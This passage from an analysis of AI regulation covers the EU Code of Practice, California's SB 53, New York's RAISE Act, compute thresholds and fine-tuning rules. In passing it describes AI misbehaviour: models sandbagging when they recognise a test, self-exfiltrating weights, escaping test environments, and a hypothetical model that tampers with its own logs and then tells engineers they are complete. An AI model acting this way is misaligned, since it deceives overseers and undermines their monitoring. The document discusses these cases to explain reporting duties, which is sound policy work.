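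If the company in the recruitment example knows that other firms connect comparable models to email and web search, it would have to give its own model such tools when testing for systemic risks. It would not have to test the model with the software firm's prompt and database of CVs, which it may never have seen.

Testers must also reduce the chance that the model deceives them, for example by recognising a test and deliberately doing badly. They need access to the version with the fewest safeguards and enough time to test it. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is about as safe as, or safer than, one the provider has already assessed, or the provider searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, the provider must allow for the extra uncertainty.

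The company then uses the results to decide whether the risks are acceptable, based on risk levels it sets itself. The Code requires the company to define these levels by capabilities and allows it to add propensities, so a company can judge a model acceptable because it is too weak to do much harm, without relying on evidence that it behaves well. The decision must include a safety margin for errors, such as tests that failed to bring out the model's full abilities. If the company finds the risks unacceptable, it cannot proceed as planned and may have to withhold, restrict or withdraw the model, or add protections and repeat the assessment.

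### Meeting a model duty by changing the system

Measure 5.1 gives examples of safety mitigations. Some change the model itself, for example by removing harmful material from the training data or fine-tuning the model to refuse certain requests. Others leave the weights unchanged, such as filtering the model's inputs and outputs, restricting API access to vetted users at first, or giving downstream firms their own tools for reducing the risks. The list also includes ways to make groups of AI agents safer, such as identifying the model behind each agent and monitoring for incidents.

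Staged access is already common in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) describes the company's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which aims to help legitimate defenders use its models while limiting misuse. Since May 2026, OpenAI has worked to equip European cyber agencies and critical infrastructure operators with its most advanced cyber models. Whether someone can use these abilities depends partly on who they are, which no test of the weights would show.

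The Commission generally does not let a developer avoid the systemic-risk classification by citing its safeguards, but under the Code those safeguards count towards making the risk acceptable. They must withstand attempts to get around them and suit the way the developer releases the model. For example, a filter on the developer's servers gives some protection when people use the model through an API, but almost none when anyone can download the weights.

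The Code's glossary uses "model" broadly to fit this approach, treating versions with different tools or safeguards as versions of the same model. Under Sun and colleagues' test, many of these would be separate systems containing one model. The broader usage is useful because it stops a company from assessing a heavily guarded version and ignoring a less guarded one. But it also means that a claim about "the model" in a company's report may be about a particular configuration.

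A separate commitment covers security. It requires companies to protect the weights against theft, including by insiders and by the model itself.

### The Model Report and what follows release

Before releasing a model, a signatory writes a Safety and Security Model Report, which is the main evidence the AI Office receives about that model. The report describes the model's capabilities and propensities, the versions people can use, and how safeguards and risks differ between them. It also contains the results of every evaluation relevant to understanding the systemic risks, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each. The signatory must explain why it considers the risks acceptable and what would make that explanation fail.

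The report must also specify how the company intends the model to operate, including the principles it should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, which topics it should refuse, and its system prompt. The AI Office can judge the model's alignment against this specification, although the company sets that standard itself. The Code requires tests for systemic risks, but not a general test of whether the model follows its specification. A model could depart from its specification in many ways that pose no systemic risk.

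The company normally sends the AI Office the report by the day of release, with only the redactions that national security law requires. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send an interim version and deliver the rest up to 15 business days later. The company publishes only a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

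After release, the company must keep gathering information about the model. If it sells products that contain the model, it must monitor the model inside them. For other firms' products, the Code suggests methods such as collecting user feedback, talking to affected groups, watching public forums and analysing logs while protecting privacy. The company must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and the matching version with the fewest safeguards. This access includes any written reasoning the two versions produce. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days. Here too, the Code exempts models that are about as safe as, or safer than, one the company has already assessed.

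The deadline for reporting a serious incident runs from the day the company learns of its model's involvement:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft or self-exfiltration of weights;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights.

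The model's provider must later add an analysis of the cause, covering the inputs, the model's outputs and any safeguards that failed. Investigators therefore need records of the whole system, even though the duty to report falls on the model's provider. It is less clear whether that duty covers every incident. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Act required OpenAI to report its agents' intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, but may not cover similar incidents in future.

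A company must update its Model Report if it has reason to believe that its case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. This could happen because of further training, new tools, or a material change in how other firms build the model into their products. The last two can require a new assessment even if the model's weights have not changed. For its most capable models, the company must update the report at least every six months, unless an exception applies, such as when the model has not changed.

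### A filtered test and an unfiltered API

Suppose a provider tests its model's hacking ability inside its own chat product, with the filters on, and the model makes no progress. The provider then sells unfiltered API access to a security firm that looks for weaknesses in its clients' networks. The firm adds its own prompt and gives the model tools for probing those networks.

Test results from the filtered version alone would not satisfy the Code. The provider's testers should have had the version with the fewest safeguards. The Model Report must compare the risks with safeguards in place against those of the fully elicited model, and must describe the unfiltered version that the security firm is buying. If the provider decided to sell that version after finishing its first report, and the sale would materially weaken the case for accepting the risks, the provider would have to reassess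 the model and update the report before the sale.

An official who reads the report should therefore learn roughly how well the unfiltered model can hack, but much less about the security firm's product. The provider has to explain its assumptions about how customers will use the model, and must keep a description of how they actually integrate it, but only "insofar as the Signatory is aware". The Code gives the provider no right to inspect the firm's prompt, tools or replacement filters, and the firm has not signed the Code. Perhaps nobody has tested whether the model, in this configuration, stays within the network that a client has asked the firm to examine. Tests of hacking ability do not show this, because it depends on the model's propensities.

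The security firm receives the documentation that Article 53 requires for downstream firms, but not the Model Report, which goes to the AI Office. Unless the provider shares more, the firm may learn how the model behaves without filters only from the public summary.

### Objections to the Code

Meta's complaint about scope has some merit where the Code describes how a company should organise itself. Article 55 does not mention board committees or the separation of risk monitoring from product development. To justify these measures, Samwald and colleagues rely on the article's general duty to reduce systemic risk and on Recital 114. A company that thinks this goes too far can comply by other means. The experts who led the drafting describe the chapter as a voluntary way to comply with some of the Act's duties on models, in a statement on a website run by the non-profit Future of Life Institute.

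CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter from civil society groups to the Commission, objected that the third draft of the Code made it voluntary to assess risks to fundamental rights and risks from child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the drafters had justified their approach to human rights by arguing that developers cannot know all the uses of a general-purpose model, so downstream providers should be responsible for applications that infringe those rights.

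That argument works better for uses than for propensities. The developer of a general model cannot foresee every employer's hiring policy, but a model's tendency to produce illegal images can carry over into every product that uses its weights. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that limiting prohibited content in the model is more reliable than having each downstream developer build overlapping safeguards. In 2026 lawmakers addressed part of the problem at the system level, by banning systems that generate such images without adequate safeguards.

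The final text still does not include fundamental rights among the four specified risks, but it requires companies to consider them, along with discrimination and abusive images, when compiling their own lists of risks. In its *GPAI Code of Practice*, ALLAI welcomes the removal of wording that had played down these rights. But the change may do little for job applicants, because a company could consider biased hiring and then leave it out of the detailed assessment on the grounds that weaker models can discriminate too.

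The human rights organisation WITNESS criticised the third draft for moving away from outside evaluation as the default. The final version makes it the default, with the exceptions described above, but companies still choose their evaluators and set their own thresholds for acceptable risk. Gardhouse and colleagues worry more generally that giving providers so much discretion could weaken the constraints on AI agents. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, that model providers had won important concessions and had "no excuse not to uphold the Code". He added that the Code's credibility now depended on the AI Office.

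The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with additional questions about Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, interprets the requests to mean that the office expects companies either to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. If he is right, the chapters serve as a benchmark even for companies that refused to sign, such as Meta, which may have to produce much the same evidence as its competitors.

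## California and New York: frontier models and their developers

California first tried to regulate the most capable AI models through SB 1047, a bill its legislature passed in 2024. The bill would have regulated "covered models", initially defined as those that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train, with a separate rule for fine-tuned versions. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut the model down completely, and hold back any release that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it selected models by size and cost regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings, and that smaller specialised models could turn out to be just as dangerous.

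A year later, on 29 September 2025, Newsom signed a successor, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). It kept the threshold of 10^26 operations for identifying models but dropped the shutdown requirement and the limit on risky releases. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes it as the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI, and reports that Newsom called it a blueprint for other states. The act took effect in January 2026. Most of its duties fall on companies, and it uses models mainly to determine which companies those are.

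### How one training run brings in a company

The definitions build on one another. In the enacted text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, they run as follows:

- A foundation model is an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks.
- A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including any later training by the developer.
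- A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or has started to train one.
- A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

A company can therefore become a frontier developer through a single training run, before that run is finished. It also seems to remain one even if its later models are all smaller, because the definition covers anyone who "has trained" a frontier model. The software firm and the employer in the recruitment example have no obligations under SB 53, since neither trains models on this scale.

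These terms rest on an odd definition of "artificial intelligence model". SB 53 defines it as an "engineered or machine-based system" that operates with varying autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs. This is nearly the OECD's definition of an AI *system*, which the EU adopted to define AI systems. The wording may be a mistake, but it matters less in California than it would in the EU, because SB 53 has no separate duties for systems. Other parts of the text suggest that "model" means the trained parameters. For example, developers "deploy" a frontier model when they make it available to someone else for use, modification, copying or "combination with other software", which implies that the other software is not part of the model.

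The definition leaves some doubt about what a developer has to describe when it sells the same weights with two sets of safeguards, as Anthropic does with Fable and Mythos. The law requires a new report for a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an old one, but it leaves each large developer to explain how it decides when a modification is substantial.

### What California requires

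A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. The framework covers the company's internal governance and describes how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what protections it applies, and how it uses outside assessors, secures unreleased weights and responds to incidents. The company must review the framework at least once a year and publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

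A California State Assembly analysis of the bill notes that it sets no specific standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A thin framework could therefore be lawful. But developers must comply with whatever they write, so the state can now enforce a safety policy that a company could once have abandoned quietly. This gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise less, which it can do at each yearly review.

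The main duty that attaches to each model is the transparency report, which every frontier developer must publish by the time it releases a new frontier model. A developer with less than $500 million in revenue only has to give a website, a way to get in touch, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They can include all this in the system card, which they would probably publish even if the law didn't require a report.

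SB 53 does not require the full evaluation results or the specification of intended behaviour that the EU Code requires in a Model Report. But California's transparency reports are public, whereas the EU report is available to the public at most as a summary.

Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and from 2027 the office will publish an anonymised summary each year.

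SB 53 also forbids companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. Nearly all the evidence under SB 53 comes from the companies, so the law relies heavily on this rule and on employees who are willing to contradict their employer. It protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who raised the concern.

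An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Once the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the company's action, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. SB 53's protection is fairly narrow, though, because an engineer who discovers a problem outside their own job would have to rely on California's older, more general whistleblower law.

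The penalty is up to $1 million per violation and applies only to large frontier developers. Only the Attorney General can sue for it. A smaller company that trains a frontier model without publishing a transparency report breaks the law but is not subject to the penalty.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as trusting companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies check their claims. The text of the law develops the companies' role much more than the public checks. SB 53 does not let the Office of Emergency Services test a model, demand its weights or order an outside audit. The office reviews the incident reports it receives, and the Attorney General can go to court. The report concludes that California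 will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

### New York's version

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in 2025 and replaced its text in March 2026 with one modelled on SB 53. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final law omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protections that were in earlier drafts, and lowers the fines. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) gives the law's effective date as 1 January 2027.

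The amending bill published by the New York State Senate has the same definitions as California's law for a foundation model, a frontier model and both kinds of developer, and it requires the same contents in the transparency report. It differs mainly in how the state will administer and enforce the law.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
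| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Normal deadline for incidents | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining that one occurred, or from having enough facts to believe so |
| Maximum penalty for large developers | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act |
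| Registration and fees | None | Disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years, and a share of the office's costs |
| Power to add requirements | Mostly left to the legislature | The office can make rules, including new reporting requirements |

Under the registration rule, a large frontier developer needs a current disclosure statement, much like a licence, to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The office can charge $1,000 for each day that the statement is missing. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, but not how its models behave, and the law does not tell the office to judge whether a model is safe before accepting the statement.

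New York's power to make rules may matter more. The office can make rules requiring companies to send it their frameworks, or to provide more information after an incident, without new legislation. It also has stricter wording to apply, since New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each topic, while California requires only a description of how the company "approaches" it.

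The shorter deadline of three days gives a developer enough time to warn a regulator but often too little to find out why a model did something, particularly if the cause lies in another company's tools or instructions. Both states allow the developer to file an amended report later, but unlike the EU Code, neither requires an analysis of causes.

### Evading control and deceiving the developer

Neither law mentions the alignment of AI models, but both contain duties about it, nearly all of which depend on two definitions. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of these things:

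- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

The first concerns misuse more than alignment, because a model that helps a terrorist on request is doing what its user intends. The third is the clearest alignment clause in either law, but it is narrow. It covers a model that evades its developer's control, for example by copying itself to an outside server, only if harm on the stated scale is foreseeable.

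The second definition is of a critical safety incident, which triggers the duty to report. Three of its four branches require actual harm: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with the weights, death or injury from a loss of control (which neither law defines), and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth requires no injury and applies when a frontier model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" of that developer. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk.

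Suppose a frontier model writing software for its developer's engineers edits the program that logs its actions, then tells the engineers that the logs are complete. That would be deception against the developer to subvert its monitoring. The developer would not have to report it if it happened in a test built to see whether the model would tamper with logs, but might have to if it happened during an ordinary coding benchmark, since the exception covers only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior". The fourth branch would not apply if the model deceived the software firm that sells the recruitment tool, because that firm is not the frontier developer.

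The developer is also the first to judge whether the episode shows materially increased catastrophic risk. One altered log file may look trivial, and the developer has an incentive to treat it as trivial. The definition still has some value because it makes a tendency reportable before anyone is hurt, which is unusual in incident reporting.

The frameworks put less weight on a model's tendencies than on its capabilities. Their thresholds concern whether a model has "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", so a framework can consist mostly of capability tests. The main exception is a requirement to cover risks from the company's own use of its models, including a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". On alignment, developers must describe their practices, follow that description and report. Neither state requires them to show that a model follows its instructions or forbids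 them to release one that does not.

### Most Claude models may not be frontier models

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used under 10^26 operations in training (Kaplan, 2026). These include some that advanced the frontier of capabilities, and many used considerably less. Public estimates of the operations used have typically been too high.

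SB 53 counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks. If Kaplan's figure covered only the initial training on text, a model could be below 10^26 by Anthropic's count and above it by California's. But *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, links to a clarification by Sam McCandlish of Anthropic that the figure does include training after the initial run. The two counts therefore seem to match on the largest item.

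Estimates of a model's training computation could still differ in two ways. First, chips can do arithmetic in several number formats, and they perform more operations per second in the less precise ones. The statute counts every integer or floating-point operation equally, so a company that converted its less precise operations into a smaller number of standard ones would get a lower total than the statutory method gives. Second, SB 53 does not mention the computation a developer spends on generating synthetic training data, or on training a larger model whose answers are used to train a smaller one. The European Commission counts the computation used to generate synthetic data that is not publicly accessible. A model just below the threshold of 10^26 operations could therefore fall on either side, depending on the counting method, but one that used far fewer operations probably stays below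 it on any reasonable count.

Both laws apply to Anthropic. "Most" implies that some of its models are above the threshold, and one is enough to make it a frontier developer. Its revenue makes it a large frontier developer, so it must publish and follow a framework, and the Attorney General can sue if it does not.

The gap is in SB 53's duties for individual models. Anthropic must publish a transparency report only for a frontier model, and must report a critical safety incident only if it involves one. For other foundation models, SB 53 encourages reports but does not require them. If a Claude model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations deceived Anthropic to get around its monitoring, the company would not have to tell California. In the EU, Anthropic would have to assess the same model's systemic risks because it would be well above the 10^25 threshold.

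If a company released the weights of a model like OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b today, SB 53 would not require a transparency report, because the model's reported training compute is at most one-thirteenth of California's threshold. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b before SB 53 became law and published a model card anyway.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover more models than its reporting duties do. The whistleblower part of the act repeats the definition of catastrophic risk but replaces "frontier model" with "foundation model". An Anthropic employee who warns the Attorney General about a smaller Claude model can therefore be protected even though Anthropic had no duty to report the same facts. The drafters evidently saw that a frontier developer's smaller models could be dangerous too, but they changed the term only in this part of the act.

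Unlike Anthropic, a competitor that kept every model below 10^26 operations would not be a frontier developer. It would have no obligations under SB 53 or the RAISE Act, regardless of its revenue or how capable its models were.

### The case for and against a compute threshold

A developer plans its training runs and usually knows roughly how many operations one will take, so it can tell before it starts whether the law will apply. It could not do this if the law depended on test results from a finished model. A small firm can easily see that it is exempt. Compute is also related to capability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large training runs, calls it a useful proxy, and even Kaplan describes it as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

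*Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 paper that supports such thresholds, recommends using them only as a first filter to identify models that may be risky. Regulators can then examine those models through notifications, evaluations and risk assessments, and use the results to choose protections. SB 53 roughly follows this part of the advice, since it requires a large company to assess a model that crosses 10^26 operations but does not prescribe safeguards. The paper also advises regulators to update the thresholds and combine them with other measures. California has no second filter for dangerous models below the threshold, and its officials cannot designate such models individually, as the European Commission can.

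Better training methods gradually weaken a fixed compute threshold. In the LessWrong thread, the commenter Vladimir Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5 might have needed 3 × 10^26 operations, and that methods developed since then might be about three times as efficient. If both guesses are right, a developer could now train a model that is equally capable and no safer with about 10^26 operations, which is right at the law's threshold.

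Until recently, the more common worry was that the threshold would catch too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10^26. Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to cope with large numbers of models or keep raising the threshold. But a threshold can catch too many models and also miss better ones. As chips get cheaper, more companies can train an unremarkable model with over 10^26 operations, while the company with the best methods trains a better one with fewer. Raising the threshold would exclude more of the unremarkable models, but it would also miss more of the better ones.

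The figure is also hard for outsiders to check. Nesov had estimated that Anthropic initially trained its Claude Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 operations, but now thinks that versions 4.5 to 4.8 were probably below 10^26. If so, a well-informed observer overestimated their training compute by a factor of at least three and would have misjudged which of Anthropic's models the law covered. An official without access to the company's records could easily make the same mistake.

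SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department must consider whether companies can determine their status early and simply, and whether others can verify it. Its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page includes a form for public comments, and the first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. *From veto to victory*, by the law firm BCLP, presents this review as flexibility built into the act. That flexibility is limited, because the department can only advise and the legislature would have to pass an amendment.

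One alternative is to measure the model more directly. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies would not pass a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. A more efficient training method lowers the loss, so this measure would reflect progress that a count of operations does not capture. Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn much of what makes them useful as agents. A statute would also have to specify which text to use for the measurement, since some text is easier to predict.

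A simpler fix would keep the current threshold but use it only to identify companies. Once a company had trained one frontier model, it would have to file transparency and incident reports for every foundation model it released above some lower level of capability, whatever the training cost. This would close the gap for Anthropic and OpenAI, but it would still not cover a company that has never crossed the threshold.

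### Illinois, stronger proposals in California and federal pre-emption

Illinois has also enacted a frontier law. *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, groups it with the California and New York laws as legislation built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. AEI considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe California's SB 53 as the inspiration for the New York and Illinois laws.

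California's government now wants to go beyond transparency. In November 2026 it released a report, with advice from four outside experts, that recommends standards set by the state instead of by the companies. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), these standards would apply to all AI companies, and independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment. The report also recommends wider incident reporting and powers to cap the use of AI to design its own successors without human input and to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The shutdown proposal revives part of SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024 and which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. The governor's office cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their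 testing environments.

The legislature has not enacted these recommendations, but Newsom had already signed two related bills. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that verify the safety of AI models and systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Both apply to models and systems, so an auditor under these laws might examine either a model's weights or a finished product such as the recruitment tool.

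A federal law could displace much of this, because under the US Constitution valid federal law overrides conflicting state law (pre-emption). In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a provision meant to restrain state AI laws for years. That December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute by itself, so its effect depends on judges or on Congress. Challengers could argue that a state is regulating business across the whole country. New York limited the RAISE Act to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, which MultiState thinks may help it withstand legal challenges.

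SB 53 includes provisions for a future federal law. The act does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. California can also accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal rule on incident reporting in place of its own. New York can do the same but requires copies of the reports. In November 2026 Newsom was still accusing the federal government of failing to create any meaningful oversight of AI, and Singer, Ziosi and colleagues were presenting California's experience as evidence for a future federal policy.

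If Congress acts, the effect will depend partly on whether it pre-empts state rules on models or on systems. A law that pre-empted state rules on developing frontier models would remove most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act but might leave a state's rules on hiring software in place. A law that pre-empted state rules on AI systems would probably remove the hiring rules, and it might also reach the frontier laws, since California and New York both define an AI model as a kind of system.

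## Fine-tuned models: when a change creates a new regulated model

Training a large model from scratch is too expensive for most companies, so those that want a specialised one usually take another company's model and train it further. The software firm in the recruitment example might fine-tune its supplier's model on past hiring decisions. The resulting parameters are partly the supplier's work and partly the firm's, and the supplier's published test results are for the original model, which the firm no longer uses.

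A downstream modifier is a company that alters a model another company developed. Under Recital 97 of the AI Act, fine-tuning can turn a model into a new one, but the Act does not specify how much change this takes or when the modifier becomes a provider.

### A third of the original training compute

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a modifier as the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

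Suppose the original model took 6 × 10^25 operations to train, so the threshold is 2 × 10^25. A modifier that uses 2.5 × 10^25 operations, about 42% of the original amount, normally becomes a provider, while one that uses 10^22, or one six-thousandth, does not.

Even the smaller change could involve a lot of text. A common approximation for the number of operations is 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters the model uses for each fragment of text (a token) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. If the model uses 200 billion parameters per token, 10^22 operations are enough to train it on about 8 billion tokens, or very roughly 80,000 books. Reaching the threshold would take about 17 trillion tokens. P is normally the same in the original training and the modification, so it cancels out, and for further training on text the rule depends on whether the modifier used a third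 as much data as the original developer.

The Commission chose a relative threshold because training a large model on a given amount of data takes more computation than training a small one. Its earlier draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), set fixed thresholds of about 3 × 10^21 operations for the ordinary duties and 3 × 10^24 for the systemic-risk duties. Under the draft, the change of 10^22 operations would have made the modifier a provider with ordinary duties. For this model, the lower threshold in the final rule is about 6,000 times the one in the draft.

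If a modifier does not know how much computation the original model took and cannot estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations if the original presents systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 if it does not. A modifier that uses 5 × 10^24 operations on the example model is therefore well below the threshold if it knows the original figure, but above it if it does not. This gives modifiers a reason to ask the original developer for the figure, though the developer may prefer to keep it secret.

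Even a disclosed figure may not show whether a change crosses the threshold in a close case, because the Commission accepts estimates of training compute with an error margin of 30%. If the original developer reports 6 × 10^25 operations but actually used 7.8 × 10^25, the change of 2.5 × 10^25 is more than a third of the reported figure (2 × 10^25) but slightly less than a third of the true one (2.6 × 10^25).

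The European Commission expects those who modify a model to become providers only in exceptional circumstances and describes the test as mainly forward-looking, so few companies will be affected soon.

### What the new provider owes

A modifier that becomes a provider has to meet the Article 53 duties only for its own change. It documents what it did to the model, and its copyright policy and training summary cover only the data it added. The original company remains the provider of the original model.

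The Article 55 duties on systemic risk have no such limit. If the original model presents systemic risk, as one trained with 6 × 10^25 operations normally does, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too. The modifier must therefore notify the Commission and comply with Article 55. The April draft stated that the modifier would have to make a new assessment of the modified model's risks, using any available information about the original. The final guidelines omit this explanation, but it is hard to see how a company could assess the systemic risk of a change without assessing the resulting model.

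If the original company does the same 2.5 × 10^25 operations of extra training itself, the Commission's single-model rule applies and there is no new model. The company must update its documentation and, for a systemic-risk model, keep assessing the risks. The draft would have treated very large changes by the original company as creating a new model. Dropping that idea probably matters little, because the same company is responsible either way.

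When a software firm fine-tunes a model through its supplier's API, it may not be obvious which company modified the model. The firm chooses the data, but the weights stay on the supplier's machines. The European Commission says that control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding who made the modification, so the supplier might be responsible for the effects of data it did not choose.

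### Changes below the threshold

The guidelines do not specify who is responsible when a modifier stays below the one-third threshold. In *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the law firm Orrick infers that the original provider remains responsible, even for changes it did not make, unless the modifier puts the model on the market under its own name. But the Act does not require modifiers to tell the original provider about their changes. Orrick therefore advises providers to require this notice in their contracts, along with audit rights, limits on fine-tuning and compensation for any fines the modifier causes.

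Such contracts are hard to combine with open weights. A licence that restricts modification too much is no longer free and open-source under the Act, and the provider would lose its exemption from the documentation duties. The Commission allows proportionate, safety-oriented restrictions on use. Even so, a company that publishes its weights has no practical way of knowing about every altered copy.

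Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, argue that the original provider should not be responsible for other companies' changes, because it often won't know about them. In their example, an organisation fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on hate speech. If only original providers had duties, nobody would have to assess the resulting chatbot, since the original provider did not do the fine-tuning and an ordinary chatbot is not a high-risk system. Orrick's inference is a reasonable reading of the guidelines, but Hacker and Holweg are right that it assigns the duty to a company that may be unable to carry it out.

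The guidelines also do not specify whether the compute used in successive changes should be added together. Three rounds of fine-tuning at 8 × 10^24 operations each would together exceed the example's threshold of 2 × 10^25, although each round alone would be well below it. Orrick recommends that modifiers keep a running total.

A change can also push a model over the systemic-risk threshold without making anyone responsible for assessing it. Suppose the original model took 9 × 10^24 operations to train and another company adds 2 × 10^24. The total of 1.1 × 10^25 is above the Act's threshold of 10^25, but the modifier used only 22% of the original amount, which is below the one-third criterion for treating it as a provider. The April draft covered this case by adding the two figures, on the grounds that the original provider would never have assessed the model for systemic risk. The final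 rules for modifiers contain no such test. The Commission could still treat the modifier as a provider, since the one-third criterion is only indicative, but the modifier would have little warning.

### California adds the operations together

California's SB 53 counts the compute from a developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, together with the original training run, toward its threshold of 10^26 operations, with no one-third rule. Suppose a company trains a base model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then uses 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the company becomes a frontier developer even though neither stage alone exceeds the threshold.

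The answer is less clear if another company does the second stage. The result is a frontier model on the cumulative count. But SB 53's definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that the person has used, or intends to use, to train the model. The second company used only 3 × 10^25 operations, and the company that trained the base model used 8 × 10^25. Read literally, the definition covers neither company, so nobody has to publish a transparency report for the model.

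A court might instead attribute the total to the second company, which would stop companies from avoiding the law by dividing a training run between them. But then anyone who fine-tuned an open-weight model already above 10^26 operations would become a frontier developer, however little training they did. The literal reading avoids that result and seems more likely to be correct. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definitions and has the same difficulty.

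| Original model | Change | EU guidelines | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10^25 | Another company adds 10^22 | Modifier does not become a provider | Below the threshold |
| 6 × 10^25 | Another company adds 2.5 × 10^25 | Modifier becomes provider of a systemic-risk model | Total of 8.5 × 10^25, below the threshold |
| 8 × 10^25 | Original company adds 3 × 10^25 | Same model, same provider | Total of 1.1 × 10^26; the company becomes a frontier developer |
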